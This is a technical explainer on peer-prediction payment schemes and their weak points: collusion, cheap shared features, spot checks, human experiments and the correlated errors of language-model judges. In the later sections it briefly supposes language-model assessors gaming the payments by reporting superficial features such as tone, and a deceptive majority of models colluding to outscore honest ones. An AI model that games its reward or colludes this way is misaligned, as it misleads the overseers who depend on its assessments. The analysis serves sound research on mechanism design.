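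The correlated agreement mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues counts two reports as matching if their entry in the Delta matrix is positive, so "weak" and "mixed" now match. Honest assessors earn 0.32, the sum of all the positive entries. No strategy can earn more, because a strategy only determines which entries are added, and honest reporting already includes every positive entry and no negative ones. An assessor who always gives the same rating earns zero, because the sum then consists of whole rows or columns, each of which adds up to zero.

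Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness, which means that no combination of strategies scores higher than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the signal scores strictly lower. A mechanism is strongly truthful if honesty scores strictly higher than every other combination of strategies, except a relabelling that all participants share. Correlated agreement isn't strongly truthful in this example, because merging "weak" and "mixed" scores 0.32, the same as honesty.

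No other table of scores would do better here. The reason lies in the four scores for pairs made up of "weak" and "mixed". If the two exact matches score no more in total than the two mismatches, A loses nothing by swapping the two labels while B stays honest. If the exact matches score more, the assessors gain by merging the two ratings, either into "weak" or into "mixed". Shnayder and colleagues prove this for every Delta matrix with the same pattern, even if the organiser knows all the probabilities.

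Their data suggest that close answers are common. They examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other on 104 questions. Simple matching is strongly truthful if every pair of different grades is negatively correlated. This held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. Correlated agreement was strongly truthful, apart from some possible relabellings, for roughly half of the questions.

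The organiser has to know which pairs of answers are positively correlated, but not how strongly. Otherwise, the organiser can estimate the signs of the correlations from half of the questions and use those estimates to score the other half, but the guarantee is then approximate. To keep the possible gain from lying below ε, the organiser needs a number of questions that grows in proportion to 1/ε² and, in the bound that Shnayder and colleagues give, to the cube of the number of possible answers.

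### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, showed that the general principle behind these payments is to pay each participant the mutual information between their report and a peer's. Several measures of information work, as long as they are zero for independent reports and nobody can raise them by processing a signal before reporting it. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment equals one such measure when two honest assessors have positively correlated signals, namely half the sum of the absolute values in the Delta matrix.

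The property about processing is called the data-processing inequality. For ordinary mutual information, it holds because the logarithmic scoring rule is proper. Let X be A's signal, R the report A makes from it, and Y what B reports.

1. The mutual information of R and Y is the average improvement in the log score of a forecast of Y when the forecaster reads R:

   I(R; Y) = average of log P(Y given R) − average of log P(Y)

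2. Compare a forecaster who sees A's signal X with one who sees only the report R.
3. A produced R from X, perhaps with the help of a coin, and knew nothing else about Y. So R contains no information about Y that X lacks, and the forecaster who has seen X would learn nothing more from R.
4. That forecaster's true belief is P(Y given X). The log rule gives the true belief the highest expected score, so the forecast P(Y given R) cannot do better on average.
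5. The average of log P(Y) is the same for both forecasters, because A's report does not affect it. Subtracting it gives I(R; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

In the example with three ratings, honest reports share 0.251 nats (natural-log units) of information. If the assessors report "weak" and "mixed" as the same rating, the shared information falls to 0.237 nats, although merging them raised the payment for exact matches.

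A does best to report X whether or not B is honest, and the same holds for B. Mutual information is symmetric, so when an honest participant starts to distort their reports, the expected payments of the others fall or stay the same. However, Step 3 assumes that A and B report independently. If they had talked about the files, A's report could reveal something about B's that wasn't in A's signal, and the inequality would no longer apply.

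The framework is not yet a mechanism, because the organiser sees only the reports, not their probabilities. Kong and Schoenebeck prove the guarantee for an unlimited number of questions, where the observed frequencies equal the probabilities. With few questions, the frequencies can be far from the probabilities. Suppose there are only two files and the organiser computes the mutual information of the observed reports. The result is log 2, or 0.69, if each assessor wrote one "yes" and one "no", and zero otherwise. With the yes-or-no signals above, two honest assessors earn 0.20 on average, while an assessor who writes one "yes" and one "no" without opening either file earns 0.34 against an honest peer.

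A better estimate cannot fully solve this. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes that no payment based on a fixed number of questions can equal mutual information exactly on average. The probability of any set of reports on T questions is a product of T probabilities, so the expected payment is a polynomial in those probabilities, while mutual information contains a logarithm and is not a polynomial.

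### A determinant instead of a logarithm

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, solved the problem by measuring information with a polynomial, the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. With two possible answers, the determinant is P(both "yes") × P(both "no") minus the product of the two probabilities of disagreement. It is 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0975 in the subsidy files, and zero when reports are independent.

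For questions with C possible answers, the mechanism needs at least 2C questions:

1. Split the questions into two parts with at least C questions in each.
2. For each part, make a C-by-C table that counts how often A gave each answer when B gave each answer.
3. Pay A the determinant of one table times the determinant of the other.

The two parts are independent, so the average payment is proportional to the square of the true determinant. Squaring also removes the determinant's sign. In Kong's illustration, two participants with opposite tastes answer 11 questions, and the two determinants are −6 and −4. The payment is their product, +24, so neither participant has a reason to imitate the other.

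The proof uses the fact that determinants multiply. A's strategy is a table giving the probability of each report for each signal, so the determinant for the reports is the determinant for the signals multiplied by that of the strategy. The strategy's determinant is never larger than 1 in absolute value, and it reaches 1 in absolute value only if A is honest or relabels the answers consistently. An assessor who reports "yes" for half of the "no" signals has a strategy with determinant 0.5, and the expected payment falls to a quarter. An assessor who always reports "yes" has a strategy with determinant 0 and earns nothing on average.

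Kong calls a mechanism dominantly truthful, a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium, if it meets two conditions. Honesty must maximise a participant's expected payment whatever the others do, and it must earn strictly more than any other strategy except relabelling if at least one informative peer is honest. A peer is informative if the matrix of joint probabilities for the participant and that peer has a nonzero determinant. A flat fee meets the first condition but not the second.

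Kong proves separately that the determinant mechanism also pays a group most when all its members are honest, which dominant truthfulness alone doesn't ensure. The mechanism needs neither a common prior nor any knowledge of the correlations, but it assumes that each participant treats all the questions the same way. This is reasonable if participants receive the questions in independent random orders. Correlated agreement doesn't need this assumption, because its expected payment depends linearly on the joint frequencies of the reports.

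The exact guarantee comes with a very noisy payment. With four of the subsidy files, two in each part, honest assessors earn 0.038 on average, but the payment is zero about 92% of the time, +1 about 6% of the time and −1 about 2%. Adding questions reduces the noise, but allowing more possible answers per question makes the determinant small. With five possible answers, it cannot exceed 1/3,125. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) looks for other polynomial measures with the same guarantee, and so gives the organiser some choice.

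Kong also shows that the payments can rank participants by the quality of their work without the organiser seeing any correct answers. If at least three participants are informative and their signals are independent given the truth, the difference between two participants' expected payments is proportional to the difference in how closely their reports track the truth. Kong measures this closeness with the squared determinant. The ranking can fail if participants share a source of error.

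### Source, target and expert

The question of whether this particular subsidy will work comes up only once, and the assessors answer it with a chain of reasoning, not a word from a fixed list. Neither fits a table of counts. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, need only one question and three participants, each with a different role. The target reports a signal, the expert forecasts the target's report, and the source gives the expert information. To score the source:

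1. The expert states a probability for each report that the target might make.
2. The expert reads the source's report and revises the forecast.
3. The target's report arrives, and the source earns

   log P(target given source) − log P(target)

The score for the reports is the expert's estimate of their pointwise mutual information. The expert earns a log score, so it has a reason to forecast honestly.

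With the yes-or-no signals above, a source who reports "no" lowers the forecast of "yes" from 0.55 to 0.33. If "no" is the source's true signal, the expected scores are:

honest "no": 0.333 × log(0.333/0.55) + 0.667 × log(0.667/0.45) = +0.095

false "yes": 0.333 × log(0.727/0.55) + 0.667 × log(0.273/0.45) = −0.241

A source with the signal "yes" expects to score +0.067 by reporting honestly and −0.257 by lying. Averaged over both possible values of the source's signal, honesty scores 0.079, the mutual information between the two signals. If the expert already has relevant knowledge, the average is the information that the source adds to it, so a source who repeats what the expert knows scores zero.

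Schoenebeck and Yu prove that their mechanisms are strongly truthful. The organiser doesn't need to know the prior, and the prior doesn't have to be symmetric across the three participants. But the expert has to anticipate how the others behave. If the source and target always write "yes" and the expert knows it, the expert's first forecast is already 100% and the source earns zero. If the expert still expects honest reports, the source earns log(0.727/0.55), or 0.28, every time, which is more than three times the average for honesty.

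Kong and Schoenebeck identify the same weakness in Miller and colleagues' original method, where the organiser's forecasts assume that everybody is honest. BTS avoids it because people who plan to write "yes" will also predict "yes", so the average information score in BTS is at least as high under honesty as in any other equilibrium.

The source's score is the easiest of these payments to extend to free text. Two assessors will almost never write the same paragraph, so counting matches is useless. This score requires only an expert who can assign a probability to the target's paragraph before and after reading the source's. A language model can do this by summing the log-probabilities of the paragraph's tokens, and Qiu and colleagues use one as the expert. The proofs, however, assume an expert who knows the true probabilities.

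### What no mechanism can guarantee

All of these mechanisms pay the same if everyone reverses "yes" and "no". Kong and Schoenebeck prove that an organiser who knows nothing about the prior cannot avoid this. Suppose 55% of signals are "yes" in one world, and a second world is identical except that the labels are swapped. Honest people in each world produce the same reports as people who reverse their answers in the other, so any mechanism must pay both groups the same. If honesty always paid strictly more than reversal, honest people in the first world would have to earn both more and less than honest people in the second, which is impossible. This is probably a minor problem in practice, because reversing answers requires coordination, takes as much work as honesty, and pays no more.

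Other limits depend on what the organiser knows. A participant's expected payment for a report is the average of the possible payments, weighted by the participant's beliefs. When the organiser scores each question separately, the payment rule therefore divides the space of possible beliefs into regions with flat boundaries, one region for each report. With one question and two answers, a belief is just the chance that a peer says "yes", and people with opposite signals can hold the same belief if their priors differ. With many questions, that chance can be compared with the chance of "yes" on other files. If signals are positively correlated, everyone who holds "yes" expects a higher chance of "yes" on this file than on the others, and everyone who holds "no" expects a lower one, whatever their prior. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) studies geometric conditions of this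 kind, which determine which families of signal distributions allow a truthful mechanism.

The comparison with other files works only if the files are alike. Suppose that "yes" is far more common among bakeries than among other firms. An assessor whose honest answer on a bakery's file is "no" might still expect a peer to write "yes" with probability 0.70, compared with 0.55 across all files, and would then expect a higher score for falsely writing "yes". *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) treats this as a serious limitation and gives the example of online maps, whose users answer questions about very different places. Research questions and essay prompts probably differ from one another even more.

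The table compares the mechanisms covered so far. C is the number of possible answers.

| Mechanism | Reports | Questions needed | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for matching | Answer | 1 | People think their own signal the likeliest for a peer | Truthful equilibrium, but always giving the same answer pays at least as much |
| Miller–Resnick–Zeckhauser | Answer | 1 | Organiser knows the common prior | Strict truthful equilibrium; others may pay more |
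| BTS | Answer and prediction | 1 | Common prior; very large group | Truthful equilibrium with the highest average information score |
| Robust BTS, two answers | Answer and prediction | 1 | Common prior; at least 3 people | Strict truthful equilibrium, but always giving the same answer can pay more |
| Robust BTS, many answers | Answer and prediction | 1 | Common prior; self-predicting beliefs | Truthful equilibrium |
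| Peer Truth Serum | Answer | 1, plus a published distribution | Published distribution close to the common prior | Truthful equilibrium |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Answers | 3 in total, 2 per person | Two answers; positive correlation; similar questions | Strongly truthful |
| Correlated agreement | Answers | 3 in total, 2 per person | Organiser knows the signs of the correlations; similar questions | Informed truthful |
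| Mutual information | Answers | Unlimited | Similar questions; independent reporting | Dominantly truthful; honesty by all pays the most |
| Determinant | Answers | 2C | Similar questions; independent reporting; one strategy for all questions | Dominantly truthful and informed truthful |
| Source, target and expert | Answers from source and target; forecasts from the expert | 1 | Common prior that the expert knows; 3 people | Strongly truthful |

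## How can a group earn more by coordinating than by being honest?

Even in a truthful equilibrium, several people who change their strategy together may gain, and they have four main ways to do it:

| Strategy | Example | Where it can pay as well as honesty, or better |
|---|---|---|
| One answer for everything | All assessors always write "yes" | Payment for matching, Miller–Resnick–Zeckhauser, Robust BTS |
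| Swapped labels | All assessors write "yes" for "no" and "no" for "yes" | Any mechanism whose organiser knows nothing about the prior |
| A cheap shared feature | All assessors write "yes" if the file is long | Any mechanism whose organiser doesn't know how honest judgements are distributed |
| A partial coalition | Some assessors go by length and the rest are honest | Depends on the size of the coalition and what its members know |

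### Always giving the same answer

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give the example of a plumber whose clients review him. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their clients and bad ones 15%, and clients start out 80% sure that this one is good. The review site pays for a report only if it matches the report of one other client. Matching negative reports earn $2.62 each, and matching positive ones earn $1.54. Honesty is an equilibrium because a client whose peer is honest expects to lose at least $1 by lying. But honest clients earn only about $1.40 on average, while clients who all write "negative" whatever happened earn $2.62 every time.

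Changing the payment amounts would not help as long as the site compares each report with only one other. To make honesty an equilibrium, the site has to pay more for matching a given report than for contradicting it. Honest clients sometimes disagree, so on average they earn less than the larger of the two matching payments. A coordinated group can collect that larger payment every time.

With at least four clients, the site can pay a client whose report matches all but one of the others. In the plumber example, a negative report earns $12.37 if exactly one of the other three reports is positive, and a positive report earns $6.29 if exactly two are. A client who contradicts three identical reports gets a token sum, and all other combinations earn nothing. If everyone reports "negative", each client can now gain by switching. Honesty becomes the only equilibrium in which all clients follow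 the same non-random strategy, at an average cost of about $1.82 per report. A version that costs about $1.30 allows other equilibria of this kind, but clients earn less in them than by being honest.

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, also leave the other equilibria in place and make honesty pay the most. They show that the method of Miller and colleagues has seven to nine equilibria when there are two possible answers, including honesty, the two constant answers, several partly random strategies and, for some priors, swapped labels. Their scoring rule makes honesty pay more than every other equilibrium except the constant answers. To make the constant answers pay less too, their mechanism fines each participant if all the *other* participants gave the same report. Participants cannot affect their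 own fine, so it doesn't change their incentives, but a group that always gives the same answer is fined every time.

This mechanism also pays participants less for swapping labels than for being honest, because the organiser knows which answer should be more common. It works only if the organiser knows the prior, the two answers are not equally common, and there are enough participants that honest ones are rarely unanimous. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 participants are enough when the share of people with the more common signal could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

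Dasgupta and Ghosh score assessors across several similar questions, so that giving the same answer every time earns nothing. The organiser doesn't need to know the prior for this to work. However, assessors who all swap the labels can still earn a reward. The method also assumes that the only thing two assessors have in common is the judgement the organiser wants.

### Reporting a cheap feature that everyone can see

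Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this assumption is often false. A student who grades another student's essay can see its length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. These features may be unrelated to the essay's quality, but the other graders see them too. If the graders all report the same feature, their reports will agree and will still vary from essay to essay, as honest grades do.

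Consider again the several hundred applications for the apprenticeship subsidy. On any file, two honest assessors agree with probability 0.70. Suppose that half of the applications sound confident, that two assessors who skim the same file agree about its tone 90% of the time, and that tone has nothing to do with whether the firm would have hired anyway. Half of the files are also longer than ten pages, which everyone can see without error. If all assessors report the same thing, their expected scores are:

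| What they report | Match on the same file | Match on different files | Dasgupta–Ghosh payment | Mutual information | Determinant, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest judgement | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.195 | 0.079 | 0.0095 |
| Confident tone | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.368 | 0.0400 |
| More than ten pages | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.0625 |

All three multi-question scores reward assessors more for reporting tone than for reporting their honest judgement, and most for counting pages. Reporting tone is also an equilibrium. If the others do it, an assessor who reads the file properly earns nothing, because an honest judgement does not help predict what the others will write.

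This does not contradict the proofs that honesty earns the most. Those proofs assume that each assessor has a single signal per file, but an assessor who has noticed a file's tone has a second signal.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers mechanisms that score reports only against each other, work for any group of three or more, and do not require the organiser to know how signals are distributed. The proof has three steps:

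1. Take any two kinds of signal that the mechanism can elicit honestly. One of them pays at least as well as the other.
2. Imagine a setting in which the better-paying signal is the cheap feature and the other is the careful judgement.
3. The organiser sees only the reports and cannot tell which kind of signal they describe, so the payments are the same as before. Participants do at least as well by reporting the cheap feature.

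If careful judgement takes effort and observing a simpler feature takes none, every participant can be strictly better off reporting the feature, even when both signals have exactly the same distribution. The theorem doesn't cover BTS, because BTS needs a very large group, but effort matters there too. When α is 1, BTS scores always add up to zero, so no strategy can raise the group's average score, but participants still save effort if they all skip the reading.

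An organiser who suspects that assessors are reporting a particular feature can remove the reward for it. In the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, the organiser could choose the comparison files from applications of the same length. Assessors who report length would then match on those files as well and earn zero, while honest assessors would still earn 0.195. But the organiser has to think of the feature first, and assessors could switch to another, such as the first letter of the firm's name. They may not even need to conspire, since assessors that are language models might all have learned from similar training data to favour a confident tone.

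### Checking a few reports against trusted ones

The organiser can also compare some reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant in a large class. The evaluator can make mistakes, as long as the evaluations are unbiased. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two ways of using these checks. Both pay assessors for agreeing with the trusted report when a file is checked. For unchecked files, one uses peer prediction and the other pays a flat fee. With the flat fee, assessors' reports are never compared with one another.

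Suppose that reading a file properly takes an assessor effort worth 0.02, and that a trusted official agrees with an honest assessor as often as a peer would. On a checked file, the organiser uses the Dasgupta–Ghosh formula with the official in place of the peer. An honest assessor expects 0.195, and one who reports tone expects 0.

With the flat fee, honest work is worthwhile if the probability of a check, p, satisfies

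p × 0.195 > 0.02, or p > 10.3%

This is true whatever the other assessors do. With peer payments on the unchecked files, a group that reports tone earns 0.40 on each of those files, while an honest group earns 0.195 − 0.02 = 0.175 on every file. Honesty pays the group better only if

0.175 > (1 − p) × 0.40, or p > 56%

Even then, reporting tone is an equilibrium. To persuade a single assessor to leave a group that reports tone, the organiser would have to check about 71% of the files. Peer prediction makes this harder because it rewards the group for reporting tone, and the checks have to outweigh that reward.

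By the general theorem, the flat fee never needs more checks than the combination with peer prediction if reporting the low-effort feature is an equilibrium and pays better than honesty when reading takes no effort and nobody checks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that this condition can hold for all the mechanisms they examined, including correlated agreement and Robust BTS. A small chance of being paired with a trusted peer breaks Dasgupta and Ghosh's guessing equilibrium, but it is not enough here because reporting tone earns more than honesty.

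The conclusion depends on how well honest assessors agree. If two assessors agreed about tone only 60% of the time, reporting it would earn 0.10, less than honest work. The theorem would then not apply, and peer prediction would make honesty pay better than reporting tone, even without checks. An organiser therefore needs to know whether careful judgements agree more closely than superficial impressions do, because on hard questions they may not.

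Spot checks require someone trustworthy to read the files, and if that person is also swayed by a confident tone, the checks reward it too. The comparison also counts only the number of checks and treats payments as free, which suits grades or points better than money. Even the official can offer only a careful judgement of the subsidy's effect, not the truth. But the approach is practical in peer grading, where Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

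To reduce the number of checks needed, De Alfaro and colleagues (2015) arrange students in a tree and check only those at the top against trusted reports. Students lower down are rewarded by comparison with students in the layer above, so each layer has a reason to be honest if the layer above it is honest. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, but students have to know which layer they are in.

### Colluding inside an honest crowd

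A coalition can profit without including everyone. Suppose some assessors report tone, the rest are honest, and the organiser pairs them at random. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, two coalition members earn 0.40 each, two honest assessors earn 0.195 each, and a mixed pair earns nothing. Allowing for the cost of reading, coalition members earn more than honest assessors once they make up about 29% of a large crowd. Honest assessors then have a reason to join, which makes the coalition more profitable.

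Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (2007), calculate payments that deter coalitions on a single question with two answers when the organiser knows the prior. The payments are meant to make honesty each colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders report. This is impossible if the coalition contains more than half of the participants, because its members can then offset any pattern of honest reports. In simulations of 5,000 random problems, the cost began to rise exponentially once the coalition exceeded about a third of the participants. A deceptive majority of language models may likewise score better than an honest minority.

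A person who controls several accounts poses a different problem from separate colluders, because that person cares only about the total payment. Jurca and Faltings therefore require only that the accounts together report the right number of positive and negative experiences, even if individual accounts lie. In their simulations, one honest participant was usually enough to meet this weaker requirement, even when one person controlled all the other accounts. This protection costs more than protection against separate colluders, and the cost rises steadily until one person controls half of the accounts, then exponentially.

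The organiser cannot eliminate every dishonest equilibrium if the colluders agree on a plan before they see their signals and can take different roles. For example, some of the plumber's clients could agree always to write "positive" and the others always to write "negative". The organiser can still make such plans unattractive to some members.

If everyone talks after seeing their signals, no payment based on the reports can give them a strict reason to be honest. A client who knows that two of the other three reports will be positive also knows which report pays more, and will give that report whether the plumber did good work or bad. If everyone colludes and can share the money, the group will choose the reports with the highest total payment.

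### How people behaved in experiments

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people find these equilibria in *Trick or Treat*. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for a game about Halloween. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets in a type A house and 70% in a type B house, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet, and a clown pays the children according to what they claim to have received.

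Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each received $1.00 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. About 2,000 people took part, and the four peer-prediction treatments each had a little over 100 games:

| Payment rule | All honest | All make the same claim | Games that reached an uninformative equilibrium | Games that reached honesty |
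|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Three players, both pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players, unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split, 11% on random claims | None |
| Four players, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

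Under the first rule, players earned $1.13 on average, well above the $0.91 they would have earned by being honest. Under the second rule, about a third of players started out honest, but many groups drifted towards reporting gummy bears, the more common sweet. In exit surveys, players said they had chosen it deliberately once they realised others were more likely to have received it.

The four-player rules use the near-agreement payments of Jurca and Faltings. They stopped players from settling on a single claim but did not make them honest. Under the last rule, honesty paid more than three times as much as unanimity, yet no group settled on honesty. Only 16% of players were honest throughout. This is a problem for any defence that relies on making honesty the best-paying equilibrium, because people also have to find that equilibrium and expect the others to choose it.

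In a fifth treatment, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds of them were honest in every round. Honesty was easy, since they only had to name the sweet they had just seen. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may work better when honest reporting takes much more effort than acting strategically. The experiment did not test this, and a flat fee gives people no reason to make that effort. Kong and colleagues add that the players were told the payments but not that honesty was an equilibrium, and that a real organiser would probably tell them this.

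Tests of BTS have been more encouraging. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which items on a list they recognised, when a third of the items did not exist. BTS scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones. In a 2012 survey, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists anonymously about questionable research practices, and those with a BTS incentive admitted to more of them than a control group did, according to Gao, Mao and colleagues. Frank and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian Truth Serum in Large-Scale Online Human Experiments*, asked questions for which they knew roughly how honest answers should be distributed, and found that people answered more honestly under BTS.

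People answering an anonymous survey have little chance to learn from one another's answers, unlike the Halloween players, who did so over 20 rounds. These studies are therefore better evidence that BTS encourages individuals to be honest than that it can withstand a coordinated group. In a review, Lehmann (2024) calls the evidence that truth-telling mechanisms work "limited and generally weak" and attributes part of the difficulty to the mechanisms, most of which are too complex to explain easily to participants.

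## Do language models satisfy the assumptions of the proofs?

The proofs behind these mechanisms describe participants who have their own signals, share a prior and choose their own strategies. Some results also require errors to be independent once the truth is fixed. A developer can form a group of language models by sampling several responses from one model or by using separately trained models, and the assumptions hold to different degrees in the two cases:

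| Assumption | Several responses from one model | Separately trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant has its own signal | No | Partly |
| Participants share a prior | Almost by definition | Doubtful |
| Errors are independent given the truth | No | No |
| Each participant chooses its own strategy | No, because every update changes all responses | Yes, if each model has its own weights and reward |
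| Play reaches the honest equilibrium | Not proved | Proved for some simple learners |

### Private signals

A language model's closest equivalent of a private signal is probably its tendency to favor one answer to a given question. This tendency is fairly stable. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) sampled five open-weight models 25 times per question at each of two temperature settings, which control how random the sampling is. The most common answer changed between temperatures in only 2.9% of cases.

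Suppose a model writes "fail" in 70% of its responses to the subsidy dossier. Each response is an independent draw from the same distribution, so an expert who already knew the 70% figure would learn nothing about a second response by reading the first. A source rewarded for improving that expert's forecast would therefore receive zero on average. Mechanisms that use many questions can still find a correlation between responses, because the model leans towards "fail" on some dossiers and "work" on others. But this correlation measures how consistent the model is, not whether two observers noticed the same thing.

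A model's tendency towards a verdict is also a matter of degree, but it may report that verdict in a single word. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies this problem. In its example, each participant observes a number made up of a shared part and private noise, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The organiser asks participants to report "high" if their number is above 0.1.

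A participant who observes 0.11 believes that a peer is above the threshold with probability 0.48, so if she is paid for matching, she expects to earn more by reporting "low". Once participants like her switch, the effective threshold rises, and those with slightly higher numbers have the same reason to switch, until everyone reports "low". Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, she compares 0.48 with the 47% of peers who are above the threshold on other questions, and reports "high". However, a participant just below 0.1 does the same, so the threshold drifts down to 0 and stays there. If a developer told models to write "work" only when they were at least 80% sure, training might likewise move the cut-off.

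### A common prior

The common prior assumption holds almost automatically for responses from one model. It may fail for models trained separately on different data, but this matters less in training than it would for people, who have to guess what others will report. GRPO needs no such guess because it uses the scores that responses actually received. Its updates therefore depend on how reports are distributed over the training prompts.

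The Bayesian truth serum requires participants to predict each other's answers, and models seem reasonably good at this. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models what percentage of language models would answer "yes", the predictions tracked the actual votes much better than the models' stated confidence tracked their accuracy.

Separately trained models also share habits that have little to do with knowledge. In the same study, the models read 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and had to choose A, B, C or D after each, with no right answer. Some pairs still agreed more often than expected by chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. If all four letters were equally common, a correlation of 0.35 would mean agreeing on 51% of the strings instead of 25%. A payment equal to the agreement rate minus the rate expected by chance would be 0.26 per string, more than the 0.195 that honest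 assessors earned on the subsidy files.

### Independent errors

A truthful equilibrium requires participants' signals to help predict one another, but it doesn't require their errors to be independent. Signals that reflect a shared misconception predict one another very well. Independence matters when the organiser wants to treat agreement as evidence of truth, or to rank participants by accuracy as Kong does.

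Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority label of 100 human annotators. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of n voters into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

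The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. On the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset.

Even independent voters will often make mistakes on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. To allow for this, Kohli simulated independent voters with the models' error rates at each level of difficulty. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real models. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so shared errors on items that are hard only for models still count as dependence.

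Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight judges was 0.07. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, using data on hundreds of models, that more accurate models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer.

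Training copies of one model separately doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues used GRPO to train two judges that differed only in their random seed, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, above the average of 0.24 between different models. GRPO doesn't seem to be the cause, since it slightly lowered the average correlation among six judges, from 0.17 to 0.15.

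### When agreement is evidence

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for how often a panel's most common answer is correct. It has three inputs besides the panel size M: the models' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the probability s that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. The formula follows from a simple model of how a panel answers:

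1. Each question has its own probability p that a model will answer it correctly. Across questions, p follows a beta distribution with mean a and a spread that produces the correlation ρ.
2. Given p, the models answer independently.
3. A model that errs gives the tempting answer with probability s, and otherwise a wrong answer that no other model gives.

The probability that all M models agree on the same wrong answer is then

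floor = sᴹ × Πⱼ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), with j running from 0 to M − 1 and k = 1/ρ − 1

Liu calls this the shared-error floor, because no method based on agreement can detect these errors.

Suppose that each of the five subsidy assessors is right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so k is 1. The probability that all five are wrong is 0.3/1 × 1.3/2 × 2.3/3 × 3.3/4 × 4.3/5, or 10.6%. With independent errors it would be 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so s is 1. The table compares this with a question that has many possible answers, for which s is 0.5, and counts ties as correct, as Liu does:

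| Possible answers | Error correlation | Most common answer is right | All five give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 83.7% | 0.2% |
| Two | 0.5 | 71.9% | 10.6% |
| Many | 0 | 96.2% | 0.01% |
| Many | 0.5 | 82.3% | 0.3% |

With two possible answers, a correlation of 0.5 between models removes nearly all the benefit of asking five models instead of one. That value is realistic, since Liu measured 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 within a family and 0.68 between repeated samples from one model.

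Liu tested an extended version of the formula, which allows several tempting wrong answers, on seven benchmarks with a panel of four models. The predicted accuracy was off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and the predicted floor by 0.9 points. The largest miss was on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, where the formula predicted 53% and the panel scored 43%. The version that allows only one such answer predicted a floor of 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of general knowledge, but the actual floor was 14%.

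The four models on the panel never all gave the same wrong answer to an AIME question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they all gave the same answer and were marked wrong on 6 of 198 questions. Two of those answers were correct, but the grader rejected them because of their format. The other four errors came from shared conventions or assumptions. On one question, for example, all the models gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

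The formula's inputs have to come from questions with known answers, even though nothing in the formula is fitted to the panel's performance. Liu estimates that a few hundred such questions are enough. No questions about the subsidy have known answers, so a developer would have to take the inputs from other policy questions and assume that models share misconceptions to the same extent on those questions as on the subsidy.

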